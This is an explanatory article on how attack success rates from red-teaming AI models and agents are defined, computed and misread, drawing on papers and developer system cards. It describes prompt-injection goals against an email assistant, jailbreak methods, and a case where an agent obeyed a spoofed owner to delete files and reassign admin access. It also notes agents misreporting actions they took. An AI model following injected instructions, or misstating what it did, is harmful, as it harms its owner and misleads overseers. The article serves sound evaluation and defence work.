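# What attack success rates show about deployed AI systems tested from the outside

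## What is tested, and how a success rate is produced

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that count as successes when testers try to make an AI system do something it should not do, such as reveal a password or help with a crime. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers routinely use this rate to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a repair has made a system safer. Success rates also reach governments. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites falling success rates for one kind of attack as a sign that developers got better in 2025 at training models to resist manipulation.

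### The model, the system and the deployment

Consider an email assistant that works for one person, its owner. It reads the owner's inbox, summarises new messages and sends replies. Strangers can reach it by emailing the owner.

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text in response to input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks and that may form the core of a larger system. The target system is the whole assistant, which also includes the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, a tool for sending mail, some memory of earlier exchanges, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

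Changing the settings produces a different target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* includes this in its notation, where the response depends on both the prompt and the configuration. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), for example, the target is an email assistant instructed to send messages when appropriate, without first asking the user. If the assistant instead had to ask before every message, the model would be the same, but the system would be different and would need its own test.

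The parts often come from different organisations. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many applications built on it, and that each application can add new weaknesses, for instance by exposing the data it holds. A test of the model alone is therefore not enough to predict how the email assistant will behave.

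A deployment is a target system in actual use, with real users, data and permissions, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for the process of putting a system into use. Testers often attack a copy instead, because a successful attack on a real email assistant would send real mail. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) presents a platform for attacking AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions with little supervision. The platform's test inbox contains ordinary personal mail, its calendar has events that match the user's schedule, and its payment account has a plausible balance and transaction history. This makes the test much more realistic than an empty inbox would, but it still lacks a real owner's correspondents and any permissions that owner has granted over time.

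### What the tester can reach

With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. With grey-box access, the tester also knows some internal details, such as the source code or system instructions, but does not have the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. With white-box access, the tester can also read or change the weights and the model's internal activity.

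Authors draw these lines in different places. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reserves "grey-box" for a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and classes access to source code and documentation separately as "outside-the-box". NIST applies "grey-box" even to some attackers who have the model's parameters but not its training data. A reader therefore has to check what the tester had access to, because the label alone is not much help.

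*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to work in. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model but argues that auditors should have it as a minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

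Testing from the outside also yields evidence only about the system as a whole. Casper and colleagues note that a black-box tester cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. If the email assistant refuses a request, the tester usually cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked it. The success rate therefore measures the model and its filters together and should not be attributed to the model alone.

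### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, red teamers traditionally looked for qualitative information about which weaknesses exist and which lines of attack expose them, rather than for percentages. Much red teaming still has that aim, and a single well-documented failure can be enough to meet it.

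A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In the running example, the attacker would be the owner, who might ask the assistant to draft a fraudulent letter and present the request as fiction to get past its training.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page or a stranger's email to the assistant's owner. The person harmed is often the owner, who has done nothing wrong. NIST traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker can put a command in what should be only content. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which database software runs commands that an attacker has typed into an ordinary form.

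(NIST's own term for this is "indirect prompt injection". It keeps "direct prompt injection" for a user whose instructions compete with the more trusted ones that the developer supplied.)

In identity spoofing, the attacker makes a system mistake him for someone or something it trusts more. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had an owner but also took messages from other people on the chat service Discord. A tester who was not the owner changed his display name to the owner's. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent checked the account's user ID and detected the deception. When the tester tried again from a different channel, the agent accepted the false identity and followed orders to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. This is a case study and gives no success rate, but the agent's situation is very similar to the email assistant's.

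### One test from start to finish

Suppose the testers have black-box access to a copy of the email assistant, and want to find out what strangers could make it do.

Testers first choose goals definite enough that someone can later judge whether the attack achieved them. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents connected to office software, contains two such goals for an assistant that replies to messages. In one, the attack succeeds if the assistant sends its reply to an address the attacker supplied instead of to the original sender. In the other, the reply goes to the right person, and the attack succeeds if its text includes a code the attacker planted. The two goals look alike but test different things, because a developer who locked every reply to the original sender's address would stop the first attack but not the second.

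Testers then need attacks, usually several for each goal. People can write them by hand, or a second model can generate them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, a second model writes realistic business emails that imply permission to reply already exists but never give the assistant an order. Larger operations assemble attacks from parts. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Chinese company Tencent that draws on about 7,200 harmful requests from sixteen collections and transforms them to get past a model's defences. Some transformations follow a fixed rule, such as a cipher, so they need no model and give the same result every time. Others use a model to rewrite the request, which costs more and gives results that vary. An "attack" may therefore be a fixed piece of text in one test and a procedure for producing text in another.

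The testers then send the attacks through the interface. For a jailbreak, they type a message. Prompt injection takes two inputs. The tester places the hostile email in the inbox and then, playing the owner, gives the assistant an ordinary job, such as answering anything urgent. Each attempt should start from the same state, because an email left over from the third attempt may influence the fourth, so DTap includes a setup script with every test case to reproduce the starting conditions.

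Each exchange with a commercially hosted agent also costs money, and the host may limit how many messages a tester can send. For testing live agents, Yang and colleagues use an attacking program that stops looking for a given type of flaw once it has confirmed one instance. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it gives a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed, because the share of successful attempts in the log would depend on when the program stopped as well as on how the target behaved.

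Testers record the input and output of each attempt. The jailbreak log that Yang and colleagues describe holds the original request, the transformed version, the target's response and the verdict. If the assistant can act, the log also needs to record its actions, because the assistant might say it has sent a file when it has sent nothing, or decline in its reply after it has already sent the message. In its email tests, *AgentRedBench* checks the call to the mail-sending tool, including the recipient and the text, rather than the assistant's account of what it did.

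A judge then decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model, and the verdict is normally yes or no. A simple rule can check whether a message went to a forbidden address, but deciding whether a summary revealed something confidential takes more interpretation. Any attempt the judge gets wrong is also counted wrong in the success rate.

The last step is a division, and there are two ways to do it. Take an invented log with 10 goals and 20 attempts at each:

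| Goal | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reply to an address the attacker chose | 20 | 7 |
| Put the attacker's code in a reply to the right person | 20 | 3 |
| Forward an attachment to a stranger | 20 | 1 |
| Reveal the owner's appointments | 20 | 1 |
| Six other goals | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 12 |

Twelve of the 200 attempts succeeded, which is 6%. The attempts achieved four of the 10 goals at least once, which is 40%. Both figures are correct and are called attack success rates.

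In symbols, let *n* be the number of goals and *K* the number of attempts at each, and let *y*<sub>ij</sub> equal 1 if attempt *j* at goal *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed. Then:

- share of attempts = (sum of all *y*<sub>ij</sub>) / (*n* × *K*) = 12/200
- share of goals = (number of goals *i* with at least one *y*<sub>ij</sub> = 1) / *n* = 4/10

A reader needs the log to work out one figure from the other. The twelve successes would be 6% of attempts however they were distributed, but the share of goals achieved would be 10% if all twelve were on a single goal and 100% if every goal had at least one success. More attempts at each goal can also raise the share of goals achieved, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

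Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because it suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, whereas the published figures reflect the fraction of goals that attackers achieved, under definitions that differ between studies and sometimes within one. They also found that papers often leave the definition ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

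### Four claims that people make from the number

With the log in hand, the testers might claim any of the following:

1. This attack is possible: a stranger's email can make the assistant send a reply to the wrong address.
2. It works this often: attacks of this kind succeed in about 6% of attempts.
3. System A is safer than system B: the assistant resists such attacks better than a rival product.
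4. The deployment is safe: an owner can let the assistant loose on a real inbox.

These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an imaginary study in which a new attack succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. Saying that the new attack scored higher only describes what happened in the study, but calling it the better attack makes a judgement about cases that nobody tested.

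Specialists disagree about how much a success rate can show. Yang and colleagues treat success rates as comparable across models and present them as a direct way to rank how well different targets hold up. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such comparisons are between unlike quantities or rest on poor measurements. Inferring the fourth claim from the first is a larger step still. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, but lists among its problems that red teams sometimes miss them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standardised tests cannot, by themselves, reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

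## What quantity the rate estimates

In the invented log for the email assistant, 12 of 200 attempts succeeded, a rate of 6% in the test. The owner cares about how often attacks in future emails will succeed, and the test rate is useful only as an estimate of that. Statisticians call the true quantity being estimated the estimand. Two reports can give the same percentage as an estimate of different quantities.

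### The threat model behind a percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers should define the estimand by writing down a threat model with three parts:

- Success criteria, *s*: a rule that takes a request and the system's response, and returns 1 if the response is the behaviour the testers are worried about and 0 if it is not.
- A goal distribution, *D*: which goals attackers have, and how common each goal is.
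- Conditions, *C*: what attackers know, what resources they have and what constraints they work under.

For the email assistant, the attack might count as a success if any message is sent from the account to an address the owner did not approve. The goals might be those that strangers actually pursue, in the same proportions. The conditions might let the attacker send ten emails but not see the system prompt.

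The estimand α is then the probability that *s* = 1 when an attacker picks a goal at random from *D* and pursues it under *C*. Testers can't observe α directly. They use a judge's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong, in place of *s*, and a list of goals that somebody wrote or collected in place of *D*.

A measured rate is of little use if it is far from α or if α itself is not worth measuring. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could measure the rate of such responses very accurately and learn nothing about safety.

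Test reports usually weight every goal equally, which makes the goal distribution easy to overlook. Suppose that nine in ten attackers want the assistant to send a reply to an address they choose, and that the rest are split equally among the other nine goals. In the test, the first goal was achieved in 7 of 20 attempts. The success rate calculated from the same log is then about 32% instead of 6%.

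This also affects comparisons between types of harm, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the different sets of requests. Researchers sometimes report that a model resists requests about crime better than requests about adult content, and conclude that it is weaker on adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. Comparing the rates would make sense if both sets reflected what real users ask, but it would then show how often the system misbehaves in ordinary use, not whether it has a built-in weakness.

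### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a sound measurement of its own estimand. Validity fails if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes about one system than about the other, or if the test requests were harmless.

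Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a hypothetical medical trial that compares the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not help, because the trial would only measure two mismatched quantities more precisely. No medical journal would accept this comparison, but they find the equivalent in well-cited work on jailbreaks.

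When it is unclear what an attack success rate measures, the cause is usually the last step of the calculation, where researchers combine many attempts into one figure. Suppose testers try five attacks on ten goals, and each attack achieves two goals that no other attack achieves. The success rate is 100% if a goal counts as achieved when any attack achieves it, but 20% if the testers report the best single attack. Published papers have used the same name, "Top-1", for both calculations.

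The reported rate can also overstate an attack's true success rate if testers pick the best attack using the same goals on which they report its score. Suppose 50 attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and testers try each one on 20 goals. If the outcomes are independent, there is almost a 90% chance that at least one attack will score 25% or more by luck. The testers would need fresh goals to find out that the top-scoring attack is no better than the rest.

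### From one attempt to many

The most common mismatch is in the number of attempts. Take a single goal, and suppose that each attempt at it succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>K</sup>. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>K</sup>

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once within 10 attempts, 63% within 100, and 98% within 392.

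The number 392 comes from *Catastrophic jailbreak of open-source LLMs via exploiting generation* (Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study that Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed. It compared two ways of getting Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. The new method kept the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It took eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. This method had a success rate of 0.89.

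The rival method, GCG, searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps and generated one response using the final string. GCG scored 0.31, and they concluded that their own method was more effective.

That conclusion might be true, but the two figures don't establish it, because one is roughly the rate of at least one success in 392 attempts and the other is the success rate for a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

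They also reran the experiment to find out how much the settings mattered, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each combination of settings. On the 13B model, the success rate on a single try stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the output more random. Most of the apparent advantage of the "better" settings therefore came from trying many times.

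A second experiment measured how well an attacker could do with no jailbreak at all. Chu and colleagues, in *Comprehensive assessment of jailbreak attacks against LLMs* (2024), had compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each method about 50 tries per request but trying each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but repeating the unmodified requests was clearly competitive with the jailbreaks.

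These are old models, so the 0.83 is no guide to how today's systems behave. But anyone who reports that a new attack works within *K* attempts should also report the result of repeating the original request *K* times.

### Why the average cannot settle it

The formula applies to one goal at a time. A test covers many goals, and some are much easier to achieve than others. Consider two imaginary systems:

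- System A has *p* = 0.02 on every goal.
- System B has *p* = 0.5 on a tenth of the goals and 0 on the rest.

| Attempts per goal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

System A looks safer if each attacker gets five attempts or fewer, and system B looks safer if each gets six or more. If strangers send the assistant one email each and give up, the owner should prefer A. If a determined attacker can keep sending emails all week, B is better, unless the tenth of attack goals that B is weak against includes the ones that would hurt the owner most. B is also easier to repair, because its developer has a short list of specific failures to work on.

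System B's average success probability is 5%. Putting that average into the formula gives a 100-attempt rate of 99.4%, but the true rate is 10%. This overestimates the rate because repeated attempts don't help an attacker whose goal has *p* = 0, and they help very little when the goal already succeeds nearly every time. Since (1 − *p*)<sup>K</sup> is a convex function of *p*, its average over goals is never less than its value at the average *p*. Using the average *p* therefore gives an upper limit on the *K*-attempt rate, which the true rate reaches only if every goal is equally hard. If 5% of goals succeeded every time and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 5% for any number of attempts. An average of 5% is thus compatible with any 100-attempt rate from 5% to 99.4%.

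This also explains the experiment with random settings on Llama 2. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others moved from practically no chance to a small one, and the average hardly changed. Over 49 tries, though, those small chances added up, and a much larger share of requests succeeded at least once.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula also assumes that one attempt has no bearing on the next. Without this assumption, the probability that all *K* attempts fail is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. These probabilities often differ.

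If a developer has turned off the randomness in a model's output, sending the same email 100 times should produce the same response 100 times, so the tester has really made one attempt. (Real software is less tidy. Chouldechova and colleagues occasionally got different responses from settings that should always have given the same one, possibly because of how the software split the model across several processors.)

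An early attempt can also make later ones harder. The assistant might remember a suspicious sender, or the company hosting it might suspend the attacker's account after the third try. However, an attacker who learns from each refusal does better over time than the formula predicts.

The success rate also depends on how the attack is worded. A tester who sends one email 100 times learns how often that email works. If it's badly written, all 100 attempts may fail for the same reason, and the tester will learn almost nothing about how a better email would have done. Sending 100 different emails gives a much better idea of what attacks of that kind can do.

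### How far chance can move the figure

Even when the estimand is well defined, the measured rate can differ from the true rate, and a result of zero is the easiest to misread. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the test can't rule out a true rate of about 1%. (In general, *n* failures and no successes allow a rate of up to about 3/*n*.) If the true rate is 1% on every goal, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a system that blocked all 300 test attempts could still usually lose to a patient attacker.

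Small tests leave much more room. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, tested computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse, keyboard and terminal, on 50 cases of prompt injection. One fixed attack failed in all 50 cases against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 7.1%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 6%. Their interval is two-sided, which makes the upper limit slightly higher.)

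Xiong and colleagues divided the 50 cases by type of harm, and three of the seven categories had only two to four cases each. A single different outcome in one of these would move its success rate by 25 to 50 percentage points. Attacks aimed at disrupting a service, for instance, succeeded in all four cases (100%) against Claude Opus 4.6 and in three of the four (75%) against Claude Opus 4.8. A difference of one case is little evidence of progress, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The researchers warn that these categories need more cases before anyone can compare them reliably.

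A difference between two rates can still be meaningful when their intervals overlap. In the same study, one attack method succeeded on 12 of the 50 cases against Opus 4.8 and another on 6. Their intervals overlap considerably, running from 14% to 37% and from 6% to 24%. But both methods were tested on the same cases, and the first succeeded on every case the second did, plus six more. If the methods were equally good, all six cases where only one succeeded would favor the same method about 3% of the time, which is much stronger evidence of a difference than the intervals suggest. Correcting for the study's nine comparisons raises that figure to 4.7%. Both figures assume that the 50 cases are independent.

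Xiong and colleagues allowed their attacker up to ten attempts per case but counted each case only once in these calculations. That is the right choice because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 attempts on 20 goals provide fewer than 1,000 independent observations.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which for *m* attempts at each goal is

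1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between goals. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. If all goals are equally hard, as in system A, ρ is 0 and all 1,000 attempts count as independent. If the attempts at each goal either all succeed or all fail, ρ is 1, the design effect is 50, and the test is only as informative as 20 independent attempts, one for each goal.

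System B lies between these. The variance of *p* across its goals is 0.0225, and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 5% is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so ρ is about 0.47. With 50 attempts at each of 20 goals, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.47, or about 24. The 1,000 attempts therefore give about as much information about the success rate as 41 independent attempts would. A tester who ignored this correlation would report a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, when the real margin is nearly 7 points.

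Testing too few goals can cause a worse error than a margin that is too narrow. Only a tenth of system B's goals are vulnerable, so a random selection of 20 will miss all the vulnerable ones about 12% of the time, and all 1,000 attempts will fail. The tester might then apply the 3/*n* rule and report a success rate of at most 0.3% for a system whose true rate is 5%. Revealing the mistake would require testing more goals, because further attempts at the same 20 would also fail.

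### What developers publish

Some AI companies now report success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a prompt injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI testing bodies and several developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it measures the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts. The last column below shows what the formula would predict for 15 attempts if *p* were the same throughout, and is not from Anthropic.

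| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula's prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured rates are all lower than the predictions, which is what one would expect if some scenarios are much harder than others.

The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is the strongest, because Anthropic tested both without extra safeguards and with the same attacks. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker, because Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may have had additional safeguards. Safeguards would normally lower the success rate, so they probably don't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's higher figure of 20.0%, but it is unclear whether that figure describes the model alone or the model with filters. Anthropic also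 says that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

One comparison across different numbers of attempts is valid. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate after one attempt is higher than Opus 5's rate after 15. More attempts cannot lower GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, so on this benchmark it would also be higher after 15, even if nobody had measured it. In the older study of Llama 2, the method with the higher score also had more attempts, so the extra attempts could have accounted for the whole difference.

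Anthropic also reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. These are its figures for Opus 5 with "extended thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and without extra safeguards:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
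| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

The first two rows are real results that closely resemble those of systems A and B. The share of successful attempts is almost the same, but the successes in the coding test came from about a third of the scenarios, while all 15 or so in the computer-use test came from one. If every computer-use scenario had been equally vulnerable, a rate of 0.54% per attempt would have produced at least one success in about two thirds of them. But with only 14 scenarios, finding one where attacks succeeded is compatible with a true share of vulnerable scenarios from about 1% to 31%, if the 14 are a fair sample of the tasks people would give the model.

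The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In the computer-use test without safeguards, 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded with extended thinking on and 6.21% with it off. By that measure, the model was slightly more vulnerable with thinking on. But attacks succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios with thinking on and 9 with it off, which reverses the ranking. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so this test can't show which setting is safer.

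The browser figures should not be compared with the other two rows, because attackers had 10 attempts per scenario instead of 200 and used different attacks. The first two rows also differ in their conditions. Both tests used an attacking program from Gray Swan, but it had been trained on earlier models for the coding test and was optimised directly against the test cases for the computer-use test. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know their target so well and risk detection if they keep trying.

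Earlier cards show that attack success rates can vary greatly between settings, so the rate in one may not predict the rate in another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%.

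Breaking the results down in this way is unusual. VentureBeat says in a later article that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, unlike others, gives separate prompt injection results for each kind of environment the model works in.

The Opus 5 tables are also no longer the newest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

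### Extrapolating from few attempts to many

Attempts cost money, so testers would like to make a few and calculate what would happen after many. They can do this safely only up to the number they actually made. If a goal had *c* successes in *N* attempts, and the order of the attempts doesn't matter, the probability that a random selection of *K* of them includes at least one success is

1 − (number of ways to choose *K* from the *N* − *c* failures) / (number of ways to choose *K* from all *N*)

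Averaging this over the goals gives an estimate of the *K*-attempt rate. For the email assistant's log, with 20 attempts at each of 10 goals, the estimate is 6% for one attempt, 20% for five and 40% for all twenty. Putting the average *p* of 6% into the simple formula would instead give 27% for five and 71% for twenty.

Estimating success over more attempts than the log contains requires an assumption about goals that have never succeeded. A goal with *p* = 0.001 will show no successes in 20 attempts 98% of the time, and when it does, it can't be distinguished from an impossible goal using the log. Over 1,000 attempts, however, an attacker would achieve the goal with *p* = 0.001 63% of the time and would never achieve the impossible one.

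Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much depends on that assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. The simplest way to predict the 100-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate is to assume that *p* is 4.7% for every goal, but this gives 99%, far above the reported 63%.

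A more careful analysis would let *p* vary from goal to goal. It could vary smoothly, following a beta distribution, or about 61% of goals could have *p* = 7.7% and the rest be impossible. Both versions can match the figures for 1 and 10 attempts exactly, but for 100 attempts the first predicts 85% and the second 61%.

The second came much closer to the real result, but an analyst with only the first two figures would have had no reason to prefer it. It also can't be exactly right, because it caps the rate at 61% however many attempts the attacker makes, and the measured rate was already 63%. The analyst would still have to guess the rate for 1,000 attempts.

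Records of the results for each goal would help, because they show how the successes are distributed, which an overall percentage doesn't show. Researchers don't always keep them. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments on Llama 2 because the data others had logged were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

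## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The calculations so far count every success in the log as real, but the log records a judge's verdicts, and some of them are wrong. Suppose the email assistant's owner worries about confidential information reaching strangers, so an attack succeeds if it causes such a leak. To check hundreds of attempts, the testers write a rule that searches outgoing mail for a client's name. The rule misses a leak that describes the client without naming him, and it counts a harmless message that mentions him as a successful attack.

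Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely state their success criterion. Without that definition of a correct verdict, it is impossible to say how accurate the judge is.

### Rules, models and people as judges

The judge that needs the least compute is a string-matching rule, which searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, but because it only matches set phrases, it counts a refusal in unfamiliar words as a successful attack and an apology followed by compliance as a failed one. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 0% against every model under a string-matching judge and as much as 43% under a different judge.

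A model judge is a language model that classifies an attack as successful or not, based on the request and the response. It can be a general-purpose model with instructions or a classifier trained for this task. Model judges can detect a refusal in almost any wording, but their verdicts depend on their instructions and sometimes on the style of the response.

Researchers usually check both against people, who are slower and more expensive and don't always agree. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 pairs of requests and responses and reached 95% agreement. People also need a threshold for counting a response as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. A 3 meant that the model gave some relevant information,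 with heavy caveats or gaps. With a threshold of 4, those responses would have counted as failed attacks.

### Checking what the agent did

When the attacker's goal is an action, testers can often check directly whether it happened. They can look in the sent folder, see whether a file still exists, or compare an account balance before and after the attack.

An agent's reply is not reliable evidence of what the agent did. The agent can say it sent a message when it didn't, or refuse the request after already sending one, so a judge who reads only the reply can record a false success or miss a real one. Similarly, when an agent accepts a stranger's claim to be the owner, the text alone doesn't show whether the stranger gained any access.

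A tool call may also fail to have its intended effect. If the assistant tries to delete a file and the operating system refuses permission, the attack worked on the model but failed against the system. *AgentRedBench* checks the recipient and text in the call to the mail tool, so it measures what the agent attempted. A tester would have to look in the receiving mailbox to learn whether the message arrived.

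State checks can also be wrong. A check of the sent folder would miss a new forwarding rule that copies all future mail to the attacker. A check for any message to the attacker's address would count an empty message as a success. Some goals, such as getting the assistant to reveal the owner's appointments in an otherwise proper reply, leave no distinctive trace, so somebody still has to interpret the text. A tester with black-box access to a live product may also be unable to see its files or logs.

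### How judge errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the judge reports a success when the attack succeeded.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the judge reports a success when the attack failed.

If α is the true probability of success, then for single attempts

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

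The first term is the share of attempts that succeed and the judge counts as successes. The second is the share that fail but the judge counts as successes. "Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the test.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. Yet one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. The judge's TPR and FPR must therefore be 90% and 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. Its mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second.

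False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 3%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 succeed, and the judge flags 9 of them along with about 30 of the 990 failures. The measured rate is 3.9%, almost four times the true one, and about three quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. If the developer then halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 3.4%.

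Repeated attempts make this worse. If a goal counts as achieved when the judge flags any one of *K* attempts, an FPR of 3% would give a completely secure system a success rate of 26% after 10 attempts and 95% after 100, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

### How large the errors are

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on the same 596 responses, each already labelled by three people. Gao reports the true positive rates below, and the other figures follow from the published results.

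| Judge | TPR | FPR | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with instructions | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with instructions | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with instructions | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |

The success rate ranges from 3% to 53% for the same responses. Comparing Phi's 36% with the human figure also overstates its accuracy, because its 41 false alarms partly offset its 95 missed successes. The three general-purpose judges are small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so their results don't show how well the best current models would judge.

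In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the judges in Garak, a widely used program that sends a system thousands of known attacks and reports success rates. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in 25 categories of attack. They then compared how Garak's own judges, most of which are string-matching or similar rules, and the model Grok-4.1 scored the same attacks and responses.

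The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half of responses in six, and on 97% in one. These figures don't directly measure how much the success rate changed, because two judges can disagree about many responses and still flag the same number.

Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They calculated this range from how often Grok-4.1 disagreed with a third model, GPT-5.2. The rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way, so the shift between the two judges could be much smaller.

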